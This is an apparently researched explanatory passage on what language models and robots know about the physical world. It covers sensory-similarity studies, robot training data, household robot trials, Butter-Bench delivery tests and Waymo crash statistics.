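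The similarities between colour words in BERT matched those in human vision to a modest extent. When the words appeared in sentences, the best rank correlation was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Ignoring ties, this means that for two random pairs of colours, BERT's similarities match human vision on which pair is more alike roughly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. Warm colours such as red and orange matched better than cool ones.

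A second test gave a much higher figure, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers fitted a formula that converts the models' numbers into positions on the colour map, and it accounted for about three-quarters of the variation beyond what a scrambled version could. They got the numbers for each colour sample by averaging the models' numbers for the words people had used to name it. People who can see the samples give similar ones a similar mix of names, so even meaningless numbers for each word would probably have done well. Simple counts of which words occur near each other scored between 0.70 and 0.72, against 0.76 for BERT.

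Larger models do far better. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 three examples of human ratings, then asked them to rate how similar two stimuli were. The models received only written descriptions, such as the codes web designers use for colours. The researchers averaged ten ratings for each pair and compared the averages with people's judgments. Four of the six modalities involve hearing, and none involves smell or touch.

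| | Best correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre of instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

For pitch and consonants, the researchers had collected new human data that could not have been in the training sets. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (two halves of the human group correlated at 0.90 on pitch and 0.46 on consonants). Notes generally seem less alike to people the further apart they are, but notes exactly an octave apart seem more alike than that rule predicts, and GPT-4's ratings showed the same exception. When asked to name colours in Russian, GPT-4 separated light blue (*goluboy*) from darker blue (*siniy*), as Russian speakers do.

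The three best results are all for things people can specify with numbers. A colour code gives the amounts of red, green and blue, so a model can estimate from the digits alone how similar two colours are. No such code exists for the difference between an oboe and a clarinet, so the model has to rely on what people have written about how they sound. The octave result needs more than arithmetic, but many books on music explain that notes an octave apart sound alike.

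### From abstract features to the senses and the body

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covered many more words and features. The researchers used existing ratings of about 4,442 English words by more than 4,000 people. Seven of the rated features were relatively abstract, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six concerned the senses, including how much people experience the thing by smell or touch, and five concerned action with parts of the body such as the hand or the foot. Four models from 2023, two from OpenAI and two from Google, rated the same words under nearly the same instructions. The researchers had to ask the models how much "human beings" experience each thing, because the models kept answering that they had no body.

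People disagree about such ratings too, so the researchers checked whether a model matched individual people less well than those people matched each other. The table gives the number of features on which they found no evidence that it did:

| | Abstract features | Senses | Bodily action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
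| PaLM | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

Performance falls from left to right for every model, unless it reaches zero first. GPT-4's correlation with people's average rating was 0.93 for pleasantness but 0.66 for use of the hand and arm. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe movements in writing, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. Both explanations would produce the same pattern, so the data can't distinguish between them.

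The researchers found that GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, improved most over the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM on features closely related to vision, such as how easily people can picture a thing. Relatedness to vision accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported a correlation with people's ratings on the visual feature of 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4.

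GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 doesn't establish that pictures supplied the missing knowledge, because the two models differed in many other ways. Other results also count against that explanation. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over the older models was no larger for colour than for pitch or taste. Xu and colleagues themselves report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini, which can process images, had a slightly negative correlation with people on the visual feature (−0.08). Isolating the effect of pictures would require two models that differed only in whether they had trained on images.

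The same study by Wu and colleagues suggests that low scores partly reflect how a model answers a rating question. They trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of words, which contain no pictures, sounds or smells. Its match with people's overall pattern of ratings rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings also improved its English ones, and training only on sensory ratings improved its ratings of bodily action. This transfer suggests that the model already had much of the knowledge and learned how to use the scale, rather than only memorising ratings. Taste improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56, which Wu and colleagues think is because most words score close to zero for taste, leaving little to learn from.

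Rating tasks are also a limited test, because a model can accurately rate how strongly people experience coffee by smell without knowing what coffee smells like.

Newer models still differ from people when nobody tells them which features to consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might say "painting", "awe" or "concert". The researchers sorted the answers into sensory, emotional, social and purely verbal associations, and checked whether models used each kind for the same words as people did. The highest correlation with people's answers was about 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotional ones than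 people did, and larger models were no better.

The human answers in that experiment came from German speakers, while the models received English translations. However, a second experiment with different words and categories gave nearly the same result. When the researchers instead asked models to rate words on named features, the best came within about 0.1 of the human figure, and larger models did better. So these models have most of the relevant knowledge but leave it out unless asked, much as models recommend walking to the car wash despite having the information that a car has to be there. A novelist who asks for a description of grief may get fewer bodily sensations than a person would give, and can fix that by asking for them.

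### What people born blind know about appearance

People blind from birth show how much a person can learn about how things look without seeing them. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) gave 20 of them tasks such as ordering animals by size and sorting them by shape, skin texture and colour. Their answers largely matched those of sighted people on everything except colour.

Colour is a surprising exception, because sighted people found it the easiest of these features to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have known colour best. Kim and colleagues concluded that they mostly infer appearance from the kind of animal. Somebody who knows that bats are mammals, for example, can work out that they have fur. An animal's colour is harder to infer, and people seldom mention it.

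In a 2021 study by Kim, Bedny and others, blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow, but the two groups reasoned about colour in the same way. Both expected two bananas or two stop signs to be the same colour, but not two cars. They also gave similar explanations and applied the same reasoning to invented objects. The blind participants had learned more from conversation about how colour works than about the colours of particular objects.

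Language models have read far more than anyone hears in conversation, so they know individual facts, such as the colour of bananas, very well. But a blind person can also feel a banana's shape, smell whether it is ripe and ask somebody about the rest. Evidence that people can do without one sense when the others work is far from enough to show that a system can do without all of them.

In 2011 Richard Held and colleagues tested five children in India soon after surgery gave them useful sight for the first time. The children could tell objects apart by sight, and could match an object they had felt to the same object by touch. But when they had to pick out by sight an object they had just felt, they were right only slightly more often than chance. Within days to months, they improved a great deal. Knowing a shape by touch did not let them recognise it by sight at once, but it probably meant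 they needed little practice to do so.

### Whether text and pictures lead to the same place

Something similar may be true of models. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it as the claim that models become more alike internally as they grow and improve, whether they learn from text or images, because they all approach the same statistical picture of the world. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things, which correspond to text and images in the hypothesis.

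If this is right, grounding matters less than Harnad thought, since a model trained on text would arrive at much the same structure as one trained on images. The shared structure might also make possible a task that Bender and Koller consider impossible. In another of their thought experiments, a model trains on text and on unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to count the jumping dogs in a picture. If both kinds of data produced the same structure, the two could be aligned, much as software aligns two languages.

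Huh and colleagues tested this on about a thousand pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that an image model treated as most similar. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then counted the matches between the two lists. The lists overlapped more for better language models, but the best scores were only about 0.16, or between one and two matches out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

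Two studies from 2026 make the claim look weaker. Some similarity scores rise with model size even when there is no real similarity. To correct for this, Fabian Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), paired inputs at random and measured the score that arises by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the correction largely removed the upward trend in measures that compare the overall arrangement of concepts. The trend in shared neighbours survived, but models that agreed on which items were neighbours did not agree on how far apart they were.

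The other study, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), used much larger collections of pictures. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), its researchers found that the agreement on neighbours collapsed unless they counted proportionally more neighbours, and they concluded that the shared structure is coarse. In a collection of a thousand pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a terrier may be the other dogs. In a collection of a million, they would have to be terriers in a similar pose, and captions rarely contain that much detail.

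*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objections that some of the apparent agreement may come from accidental correlations, and that even real agreement wouldn't show that models represent a single underlying reality. For predicting what models can do, the coarseness of the agreement matters more. Text seems to teach a model which kinds of things resemble each other, but it doesn't teach the fine differences needed to tell one terrier, or one shade of green, from another.

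### How many bytes a child sees

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, argues that text could never be enough because there is so little of it. A 2025 blog post, Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out one version of his calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. At ten bytes per second for each fibre:

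57.6 million seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 10^15 bytes

A language model trained on 10^13 tokens, at two bytes each, has received 2 × 10^13 bytes, about one-fiftieth of what the child has taken in. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read those tokens.

The factor of 50 depends mostly on the figure of ten bytes, which is a guess. At one byte per fibre a second, the child's total is about 10^14 bytes. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated from recordings of guinea pig retinas that a human eye sends about ten million bits a second, or slightly over one byte per fibre. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives a version of LeCun's argument with the lower total, which is about the same as his figure for all the text on the internet. DeepSeek's larger model received a similar amount, since 33 trillion tokens at three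 or four bytes each come to between 1 and 1.3 × 10^14 bytes. In this version, the child has received about as much data as the model, even though a four-year-old has heard at most about 50 million words.

Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, though. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives over a hundred million bytes and learns almost nothing. LeCun accepts that video is highly repetitive but thinks the repetition helps, because a system can learn only from data that is partly predictable. His method, JEPA, discards unpredictable detail, such as the exact movement of every leaf, and predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next.

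In 2024 the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people use far less information than reaches the brain, with human thought and behaviour running at about ten bits a second. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and because English is predictable, each character carries only about one bit of information. Players of fast video games and people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded process information at similar rates. At ten bits a second, a four-year-old's waking life adds up to 576 million bits, or 72 megabytes, which is over a million times less than the 10^14 bytes that reached the brain.

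If learning ran at the same rate, LeCun's comparison would fail, since any large model has received far more than 72 megabytes. But Zheng and Meister's figure measures the choices people make, and people may learn from much that they never act on. A toddler who has watched thousands of cups fall has probably learned what to expect of falling objects without making any decision about them. The estimate shows that a child uses far less than the raw total at any moment, but it does not measure how much the child's brain absorbs.

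Blind children are a more direct problem for LeCun's argument, because they receive almost none of those 10^14 bytes yet learn to talk, reason and find their way around a house. So the quantity of visual data can't be what makes children understand the world. Touch, movement and conversation involve far fewer bytes, but a child chooses what to touch and immediately finds out what happens, which a model trained only on video can't do.

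### Which tasks a description is enough for

Many tasks that involve the senses depend on what people say and know. A text-only model can suggest a curtain colour for a room with an olive sofa, warn that the smell of fried fish will linger, or explain why wool itches. A blind interior decorator could also give good advice on the curtains. The evidence suggests that such advice will be broadly right but less reliable about fine differences, unless an instrument or a standard code supplies them. A paint shop can measure a wall's colour and give it to the model as three numbers, but nobody can yet do the same for the smell of a cellar.

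Users often do the sensing for a model. If someone writes that their milk smells sour and has lumps in it, a model can tell them to throw it away without smelling it. But this depends on how well the person describes what they sense. In a 2024 experiment, Shu Zhong and colleagues asked people to handle two pieces of cloth they couldn't see and describe the difference. A language model then tried to identify one of the pieces from the description. It did well with silk satin but badly with cotton denim. In a similar experiment on smells, the model was biased towards scents such as lemon and peppermint, and repeatedly failed to identify rosemary. Those models are two years old, but even a better model can't recover a difference that the description leaves out.

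To recognise something, a system needs sensor data and training that ties this data to words. For sight, cameras and captioned pictures supply both, though captions leave gaps in counting and clock reading. For smell and touch, few sensors are in use and hardly any large labelled datasets exist, so a model can't tell whether a particular avocado is ripe, even though it can explain how to check. Models might need relatively little of this data, as the children in Held's study did, because they have already learned from text what ripeness is and what usually accompanies it.

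Descriptions help least when a task requires constant adjustment by feel, such as kneading dough until it stops sticking or tightening a screw without stripping the thread. A cook can write "knead until smooth", but the reader has to learn what smooth feels like by kneading. Xu and colleagues' models also did worst at matching human ratings of bodily action. This gap matters more for a household robot, which has to knead the dough itself, than for a chatbot, which can leave that to its user.

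## Doing housework with a robot

Someone clearing a table after dinner judges a jug's weight from its size and material, and sets their grip before lifting it. They hold a wet glass tighter than a dry one, keep a half-full soup bowl level and put the biggest plates at the bottom of the stack. They know that cloth napkins go in the wash and paper ones in the bin, that somebody may still want the last potato, and that in this house the salad bowl belongs on top of the fridge.

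A robot that clears tables needs some knowledge that text can fully convey, such as where paper napkins go. It also needs tacit knowledge, such as how hard to squeeze a wet glass, which people learn by handling glasses. And it needs local knowledge, such as where the salad bowl goes. Local knowledge consists of facts and standards that hold in one home, team or firm and appear in no public data.

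### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at perceiving things and moving about. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, so people do both without effort and without knowing how. He thought people find abstract reasoning hard because it evolved so recently, though it may not be hard in itself.

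A simpler explanation is that people have written down a great deal of reasoning but have recorded very little physical action in a form that a machine can learn from. Skills that are old but well recorded can help decide between this explanation and the evolutionary one. Seeing is very old, yet software became good at labelling photographs once researchers had huge numbers of labelled ones. Legged walking is much older than delicate work with the fingers, but engineers have had more success with walking robots. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, attributes this to simulators, which produce good practice data for walking, flying and backflips but not for handling objects. Machines have gained these skills in an order that follows the supply of data better than the age of the skill.

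Evolution is more useful for explaining why people need so little practice. The roboticist Benjie Holson lists fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do but that would challenge a humanoid robot, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out. An eight-year-old has been awake for less than 50,000 hours. Dyna Robotics (2026) pretrained its DYNA-2 model on over a million hours of first-person video of people, more than 20 times as much, but no robot yet has a child's range of skills. The two explanations are compatible, since enough of the right data may still make up for people's inherited head start.

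### A gap of 100,000 years

Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated how much data is missing. He starts with the text and pictures used to train a large model that handles both, and puts the time a person would need to read or view them at about 100,000 years. He doesn't show the arithmetic, but an ordinary reading speed gives a similar figure. Somebody who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would get through 131 million words a year:

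100,000 years × 131 million words ≈ 13 trillion words

That is about the size of the larger training sets of the time. The largest reported set of recordings of remote-controlled robots contained about one year of data, which a group of people and robots working in parallel had collected in under a year. At one year of data per year, collecting a set as large as ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

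The result depends on the pace staying the same. If the total doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years' worth in about 17 years. The result also depends on counting only recordings of robots. Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, says Index, its dataset of human behaviour, grows by about 35 minutes of experience every second. At that rate, about 2,100 years per year, Index would reach 100,000 years' worth in under half a century. But a recording of a person's hand doesn't include the motor commands that would make a robot's hand move the same way.

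The estimate also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model, and that an hour of reading is equivalent to an hour of movement. Neither assumption is obviously true. A robot model can learn what a napkin is from text and pictures, so it needs the recordings only to learn the movements. In 2025 Physical Intelligence, a company that develops models for other firms' robots, introduced π0.5, which could clean up kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. That data included only about 400 hours from mobile robots in real homes, though much more came from other robots and the web.

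A large amount of data can also mislead if it doesn't cover the task. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting over 100 million parcels. That is far more than the one year in his estimate, but none of it covers handling wet glasses. Goldberg expects general-purpose robots eventually. To get there sooner, he wants companies to combine learned models with conventional engineering, put robots to work on narrow jobs and collect data as they go. His own company works this way, so he has a stake in the argument.

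### How a robot model learns to move

A vision-language-action model takes in images and instructions and outputs movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on text and pictures, then train it on recordings of robots at work. For each moment, a recording contains the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, the instruction and the movement that came next. Training makes the model more likely to output the recorded movement, much as pretraining makes a language model more likely to output the next token of a text. In use, the model alternates between receiving new images and outputting a short series of movements.

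Many developers split the work between two networks. In Figure's *Helix*, a slower network interprets the scene and the instruction, and a faster one turns the first network's output into movement commands 200 times a second. A four-minute chore therefore takes 48,000 commands.

Demonstrations mostly show somebody doing the job properly, so the robot's training data contains few mistakes. If the robot puts one corner of a towel slightly wrong, the camera image no longer looks like any in that data. Its next movement is then likely to be worse, and the errors grow. Bhatia's puzzle model similarly failed on boards that were easy but unlike its training examples.

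### What the recordings leave out

Developers have four main sources of data about movement, and each lacks something different:

| Source | What it supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| People steering robots by remote control | Images matched to the exact movement of every motor | Most force and touch, and fine control of the fingers |
| Simulation | As much practice as the developer can pay to compute | Accurate friction, contact and bending |
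| Video of people | Skilled work in many homes with many objects | Force, touch and the robot's own motor commands |
| The robot's own practice | The results of its own mistakes | Anything it can't yet do well enough to learn from |

An operator controls the robot remotely by wearing a headset or moving a second copy of its arms, and repeats an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times to produce training data. Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, quotes Holson's list of the method's limits: operators get no force feedback at the wrists and no sense of touch, have little finger control beyond opening and closing, and are accurate only to within one to three centimetres. Holson points out that folding towels and T-shirts doesn't require any of the missing abilities. This may be part of why laundry is common in robot demonstrations.

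Tiny errors can make a simulation fail. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water instead of carrying it, and nobody can yet measure or model friction for ordinary objects accurately enough to prevent such errors.

Video is the most plentiful source. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but software can't recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture. Companies now record their own video. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announced a partnership with Brookfield, a property company that owns over 100,000 homes, to build a large and varied dataset. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* found that adding human video data when fine-tuning a robot model helped only if the model had already trained on a sufficiently varied set of robot recordings.

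By practicing a task, a robot can learn from mistakes that demonstrations leave out. Physical Intelligence has used reinforcement learning to raise its robots' success rate and speed on real tasks, and in March 2026 it described a method that improves precise movements with a few hours of data. But practice happens in real time, can break dishes, and requires someone to judge whether the robot has succeeded, for example in cleaning a table.

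Rodney Brooks, whose companies' robots include the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks the whole approach will fail because it lacks data on touch. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, pictures and text because engineers had already developed ways to record each of them for people in another place or time. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has developed an equivalent for touch, so developers who train robots on video of hands are collecting the wrong data, however much they collect.

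A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person knows to tighten their grip on a wet glass. Brooks also describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

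She still lights the match, using her eyes and the remaining sensation in her hand and muscles. So fingertip touch made her faster and surer, but she could do the task without it. But she learned the skill when she could still feel with her fingertips, and a model trained on video has never had that sense.

Results from 2026 support Brooks in part. Google DeepMind (2026) released Gemini Robotics 2 in July. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that, by DeepMind's own figures, a five-fingered hand screwed in a light bulb in 36 per cent of attempts and managed a ziplock bag in 40 per cent. Screwing in a bulb means keeping it aligned while turning it, which people do largely by feel. But a simple two-fingered gripper succeeded at precise insertion 89.6 per cent of the time, so some delicate work is possible without a humanlike hand.

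Robot makers are also adding touch sensors. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a robot that has touch sensors and a camera in each palm and can pick out single pills. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that the hands of NEO, a home robot from 1X, have touch sensing and force control. This hardware can supply touch signals, but ordinary video of people can't teach a model what to do with them. The training data will have to come from robots, or from people wearing gloves with sensors.

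Brooks predicted in 2025 that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. It is too early to judge the forecast. He runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.

### Tests in unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure published a test of its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes around San Francisco. The chores were tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels. Under the rules described in 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the living-room task. Partial success earned no credit, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. The homes and objects were new to the model, but it had practised the same three chores elsewhere.

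The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A second model with the same design and the same data for each chore, but without pretraining on Index, succeeded in 9 per cent. Salvador points out in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) that 56 per cent is still too low for everyday chores. If every trial had the same 56 per cent chance, a robot would complete all three chores in a row only 18 per cent of the time.

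The comparison is strong evidence for the data explanation of Moravec's paradox, because the models differed only in their human data. It also seems to conflict with Kareer and colleagues' finding, because Helix 2.5 had no robot data in its pretraining. But Figure used human data differently, and Index may be far larger than the set Kareer and colleagues used. The test is weaker evidence against Brooks's argument, because a robot can handle soft toys, bedding and towels with a clumsy grip, and Figure didn't test whether the robots could clear wine glasses from a table.

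The success of Physical Intelligence's newest model can depend heavily on its instructions. The company's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model can use kitchen appliances that are new to it. It cooked a sweet potato in an air fryer, although its training data contained only two recordings involving an air fryer, neither of which showed any cooking, according to Live in the Future's *Physical Intelligence Trained Its Robot on 2 Air Fryer Episodes*. In an early version of the experiment, it succeeded 5 per cent of the time. After a researcher spent half an hour improving the explanation of the task, the success rate rose to 95 per cent, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. The model must already have been able to make the necessary movements, much as language models have encoded facts that they can't always recall. An owner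 who didn't know the right wording would still have seen it fail nearly every time.

Robots struggle with soft objects even on a laboratory table. *DM0* (2026) reports results from a shared test called RoboChallenge, as they stood in February 2026. The four open models it compares stacked coloured blocks in 80 to 100 per cent of attempts but folded a dishcloth in only 10 to 20 per cent. A cloth can crumple in endless ways, so a model needs many more examples to cover them than it needs for a rigid block.

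### Passing the butter

Factual knowledge is easier to add to a robot than dexterity. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) reports a test of the robot model π0.5 in which the task was to put a computer mouse on a plate. π0.5 succeeded in all five attempts when the instruction named the mouse, but failed all five when the instruction instead described it as the thing that controls a cursor. Its success rate was 95 per cent across four tasks with direct instructions and zero across four with indirect ones. Pigey, a system with a separate reasoning layer to work out what the instruction means, succeeded every time on both kinds of task.

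A reasoning model may still plan badly in a real building, however. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025), in *Butter-Bench*, tested this for Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI systems run real businesses and machines. They used a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms, which made dexterity irrelevant. Language models steered it with commands such as "drive", "rotate", "take photo" and "go to this point on the map". Three people did the same tasks through a web interface with the same commands, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance. These are the results for the three best models, which had five attempts at each task:

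| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the door | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which one contains butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until they have taken the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
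| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

People controlled the same robot with the same commands, so its hardware can't explain the difference. In some failures, the models seem to have lacked common sense, or to have had it but not used it, as with the car wash. Grok 4 sent the robot back to its charger six seconds after announcing a delivery, though a delivery is no use if the robot leaves before anyone has taken the butter. When the room was empty, none of the models asked where the recipient had gone.

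Other failures were spatial. Claude picked out the right bag as the likely one, but it lost track of which way it was facing when it turned for a better view, and gave up. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60 per cent on route planning to luck, because the models kept choosing points in a straight line through walls. Models also drove the robot down stairs until the researchers told them that it had wheels. Even then, one model misjudged the distance and drove over the edge of some stairs while trying to photograph them to warn people of the danger.

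Extra training for robotics did not obviously help. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google specialised for reasoning about physical space, averaged 27 per cent, less than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These models are over a year old, and five attempts per task give only rough percentages. A newer test suggests that systems have improved but still can't do robot tasks reliably. *WorldLeague* (2026) has 60 simulated robot tasks, sorted by their physical demands. Claude Fable 5.2 came first among 13 systems, fully succeeding on 13 tasks and scoring 28.58 out of 100 for partial progress. The results aren't comparable with Butter-Bench's because the WorldLeague tasks are simulated and require systems to handle objects as well as plan.

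### What household robots do alone in 2026

1X advertises NEO, its humanoid robot for the home, for $20,000 or $499 a month, with US deliveries due to start in 2026. Salvador reports that it will arrive with what the company calls basic autonomy, and that owners can book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated chores. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) states more bluntly that the robot is on sale but works under the control of an operator in a virtual-reality headset. Buyers are therefore paying partly for a person's labour, and letting that person see into their home. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, mentions this as a cause of doubts about privacy.

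A robot that does only one job needs less human help. Weave Robotics uses robots running a Physical Intelligence model to fold laundry in homes and laundromats, and remote specialists step in when a robot gets stuck. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that at one cleaner's, the robot ran on its own 92 per cent of the time. At that rate, it would need 48 minutes of human help over a ten-hour day. One specialist could look after several such robots, provided they didn't all get stuck at once.

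Videos are a poor guide to what a robot can do by itself. In October 2026, Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten promotional videos from robot makers. Three, all from Figure, came with a statement that the robot was acting autonomously, and five didn't indicate whether it was.

Remote operators can help with some failures more than others. An operator can see that nobody has taken the butter yet, and can untangle a shirt that the model has never seen in that state. The recording can then become training data, much as driverless-car companies learn from the cases in which their cars need help. But an operator usually feels little or nothing through the robot's hands, so a wet glass remains risky even with a person in control. An operator also doesn't know where the salad bowl goes, so someone in the household has to tell them, or tell the robot, which may not remember.

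## Driving in rare situations

A car is much easier for software to control than a robot hand. The software only has to steer, accelerate and brake, and it avoids touching things instead of gripping them. Every trip also produces training data, because the car records what its sensors detect. This data includes many examples of ordinary traffic but few of each of the many rare situations, such as a flooded road or a police officer directing cars at a junction.

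Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. They crash far less often than cars with human drivers, but they have driven past stopped school buses and into freeway construction zones, which a careful person would rarely do.

### How Waymo's crash rates compare with people's

By June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

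| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Anybody injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

By these figures, Waymo's cars had three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

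The human rates come from police reports and traffic counts in the same areas. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it counts every crash, whoever was at fault. It also raises the human rate for injuries, because people don't report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. It doesn't adjust the other two human rates, so they may understate how often people crash.

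Waymo did this analysis itself, although the method has passed peer review and the data is public. The analysis compares Waymo's cars with all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so it doesn't show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive person. It also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and the cities it covers get hardly any snow.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, independently studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its paper *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted only crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did slightly worse than people.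 Across all cities, Waymo had 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, which is close to the company's own figure.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is greatest in crashes that attention and patience prevent. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected of human drivers, and two that involved no other road user, compared with 72. Waymo had 88 rear-end crashes, still about half the 169 expected of human drivers, probably because a careful car can still get hit from behind.

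Crash rates don't capture every kind of bad driving, though. A car that passes a school bus illegally or blocks a street usually doesn't hit anything. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too few miles to compare.

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and wait until the signal ends. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began to stop or slow down for such buses but then drive on too early.

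Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. According to the filing, the software has a feature that moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. An update that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After the update, it sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the school bus, so the car drove on.

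A human driver knows that a school bus with its stop arm out is waiting for children, so a stationary car isn't in its way. The software contained the rule about stopping, but its feature for making way overrode that rule. Language models make a similar mistake when they recommend walking to a nearby car wash, because their tendency to suggest walking short distances overrides their knowledge that the car has to be there. More recordings of school buses might not have prevented the software's error.

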